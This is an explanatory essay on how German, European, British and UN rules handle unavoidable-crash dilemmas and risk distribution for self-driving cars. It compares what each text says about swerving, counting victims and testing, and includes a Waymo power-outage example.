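If a child steps out from behind a parked van five metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 25 km/h or less. At 40 km/h, it would still be doing about 33 km/h when it reached the child. To rule out this crash, the car would have to pass every parked van at no more than 25 km/h, and more slowly still if a child could step out closer. A manufacturer that lets its cars pass at 40 km/h has decided, perhaps reasonably, to accept some risk to children in exchange for shorter journeys. Once the car can't stop in time, whether it faces a trolley case depends on who is in the next lane.

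An expert group appointed by the European Commission based its advice on this idea. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) accept that it may be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They would call its behaviour ethical if it results from how the car always distributes risk, provided that distribution aims for safer roads and equality between categories of road users. The car then needs no separate rule for emergencies, because it applies the same weights as when it passes a parked van.

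This answers Twohig well, but the difficulty is now in choosing the weights. The risk-based planner of Geisslinger and colleagues works in roughly this way, and changing the weight on equality alone changed which way it went in the road case.

### Germany: no offsetting of victims, but fewer injuries

Germany has produced the most detailed official answer to the trolley problem. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry executives, chaired by a former constitutional judge. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set out 20 rules.

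Like Twohig, the Commission wants designers to prevent dilemmas through better brakes and sensors, defensive driving and limits on where cars may operate. If harm is unavoidable, the car must sacrifice property or animals before people. The Commission admits that this rule can go wrong, for instance if the property is a road tanker whose oil then spills.

It holds that no standard rule written in advance for choosing between one human life and another can be ethically beyond question. Under German law, a human driver acts unlawfully if he kills one person to save several others, but a court may find afterwards that he wasn't culpable. A programmer can't rely on such a judgement, because it depends on the details of an event that hasn't happened yet.

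Rule 9 bans any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and it bans offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". This allowance seems to contradict the ban on offsetting, and the Commission's explanation is based on when the decision is made.

The ban follows a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court on a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that treats them as mere instruments. The Commission thinks programming a car is different, because nobody knows yet who the victims will be. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. A rule that minimises casualties could be acceptable in the same way if it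 "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure".

This distinction is hard to apply to a planner, because all of its decisions come from earlier programming. If the car steers onto the shoulder and hits one person instead of five, it has sacrificed someone to save others, but it has also followed a general rule for reducing injuries. The equal-measure condition therefore has to separate permitted rules from forbidden ones, and it is very strict if read literally. Suppose a casualty-minimising rule cuts the yearly risk of injury from six in a million to three in a million for people who usually walk in groups, and from six to five for people who usually walk alone. The rule fails the condition because it makes everyone safer, but not in equal measure.

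The Commission distinguishes people who are already in danger from people who aren't, rather than action from omission. If several lives are already under threat, it thinks it may be reasonable to choose the path that kills the fewest people. Its members couldn't fully agree on this and asked for more research. Rule 9 also forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who have no part in them. This protects a pedestrian from a car that would swerve to save its passengers, but it doesn't settle the road case, where the passengers are safe and everyone at risk is outside the car.

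The Commission suggests replacing dilemmas with a catalogue of relevant scenarios, held by a neutral body that could use them to develop standards and acceptance tests. It also wants a public agency to study accidents systematically, so that test cases would come from events on the road.

### What Germany turned into law

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving took over only part of this. The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires a system for avoiding accidents that:

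- aims to prevent and reduce harm;
- gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable;
- doesn't weigh people by personal features when it must endanger one life or another.

This list omits the ban on offsetting victims against one another. The number of people in a group isn't a personal feature, so the text neither forbids taking it into account nor clearly allows it. The text also doesn't distinguish between hitting someone by swerving and hitting someone by staying in lane.

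In less dramatic situations, where the car could continue only by breaking a traffic law, the bill requires it by default to enter a "minimal-risk" state and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. The European expert group was more open to letting cars break a rule on their own, and recommended studying when they should be allowed to.

An autonomous car that stops to check with remote staff can shift risk onto other people. Before Christmas 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic signals across a third of the city. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, reports that Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests faster than remote staff could answer them. Several cars stopped at the same dark junctions with their hazard lights on, and human drivers cut around them. Waymo reported that its cars got through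 more than 7,000 dark junctions that night, and nobody was hurt. But if two of those drivers had hit each other, Waymo's comparison wouldn't have counted the crash, because neither would have touched a Waymo car.

To get a permit under the bill, the manufacturer must assess the risks and make a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements. A public authority must also approve the area where the car will operate. The car's keeper must store data from accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The keeper must therefore keep data on an unplanned swerve even if it endangers nobody, but on staying in lane only if there is an accident or near-accident. The list of required data includes speed, position and acceleration but not the paths that the planner rejected, so investigators would struggle to tell from these records whether the car had a choice of victims.

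### Equal protection or equal improvement

The European expert group's 20 recommendations focus on which groups of road users bear the risk. The group wants cars to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists if that is needed to give them the same level of protection as other road users. The recommendations don't distinguish action from omission or set a rule about saving the greater number.

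This can conflict with the German condition. Suppose pedestrians face a yearly risk of ten in a million and people in cars face four. A rule that halves the risk for everyone leaves pedestrians at five and people in cars at two, so pedestrians remain much worse off. Bringing both groups to three would satisfy the Europeans, but it would cut the pedestrians' risk by seven and the car users' by one, which is not "equal measure" in either absolute or proportional terms. An engineer setting the weights has to decide whether to equalise the reductions in risk or the risks that remain.

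The group's main demands for evidence are an objective baseline for road safety, agreed measures for comparing automated cars with ordinary ones, and continuous monitoring. It also wants independent tools for auditing the algorithms and free access to data on crashes and near-crashes.

ISO 39003, an international standard published in 2023, gives designers guidance on which ethical questions to consider but leaves the outcome of each decision to them, so it doesn't set the weights either.

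### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and is still working out the details. The Department for Transport published ten draft safety principles in June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS. The government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

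The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which the department considers a higher standard than the average driver. None of the draft principles treats harm by swerving as worse than harm by staying in lane. Under the sixth, which comes closest to covering a trolley case, a car should minimise risk to its occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, and should minimise the potential for harm when a danger arises. This could allow a car to take the number of people at risk into account, but the authorities would have to decide whether a swerve that protects five pedestrians but endangers one cyclist is "disproportionate".

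One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one participant in a research workshop had suggested a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this, partly because British trials will be too small to show whether a car has met it. In Waymo's American benchmark, human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 14 million miles without one before anybody could be 95% confident that it was doing better. The department prefers to use simulation, test tracks and real roads to assess a car's behaviour before it goes into service. It would check, for example, whether the car anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. The government will then review the whole fleet's performance every year.

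The department held six workshops on what people mean by careful and competent driving. Participants described habits such as anticipating hazards and keeping to a suitable speed, and expressed moderate support for the standard. Nobody used their answers to decide whom a car should hit, which is the question people answer in the Moral Machine.

The tenth principle matters most for learned planners. If a developer uses data from human drivers, those drivers should be representative of sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. A planner trained on unfiltered human driving, including what people do in a panic, would have trouble meeting this condition. The principle covers driving data but not moral judgements that a developer might collect to train a reward model.

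### The United Nations regulation

*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted a regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to governments on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, it takes effect early in 2027. Headlines such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) can give the impression that the rules already apply.

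It sets much the same standard as the British draft, that a car should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explaining that it relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on three requirements for manufacturers. They must have a safety management system, monitor and report on their cars in service, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the car is free from unreasonable risk. A parallel set of global rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

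| Official text | Is harm by swerving worse than harm by staying? | May the car count people? | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission | Not as such, but being already in danger may matter | Only through general rules that lower everyone's risk equally | Scenario catalogue, study of accidents |
| German bill of 2021 | No distinction | Left open | Permit, risk assessment, stored data |
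| European expert group's recommendations | No distinction | Left open, with a demand for fair distribution | Baseline, monitoring, audits |
| Draft British principles | No distinction | Left open, with a limit on risk to any group | Behaviour before approval, yearly review |
| UN regulation | No rule in the official summaries | No rule in the official summaries | Safety case, monitoring in service |

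A safety case gives the manufacturer much freedom to choose what to argue. The manufacturer could present strong evidence that its cars detect hazards early and seldom hit anyone, without mentioning what they would do if they had to hit either the five people in the lane or the one on the shoulder. Governments are still working on guidance on how to interpret the rules, and a revised draft came before the UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Approval authorities that want to know how a planner handles a forced choice may have to request a test of this themselves.
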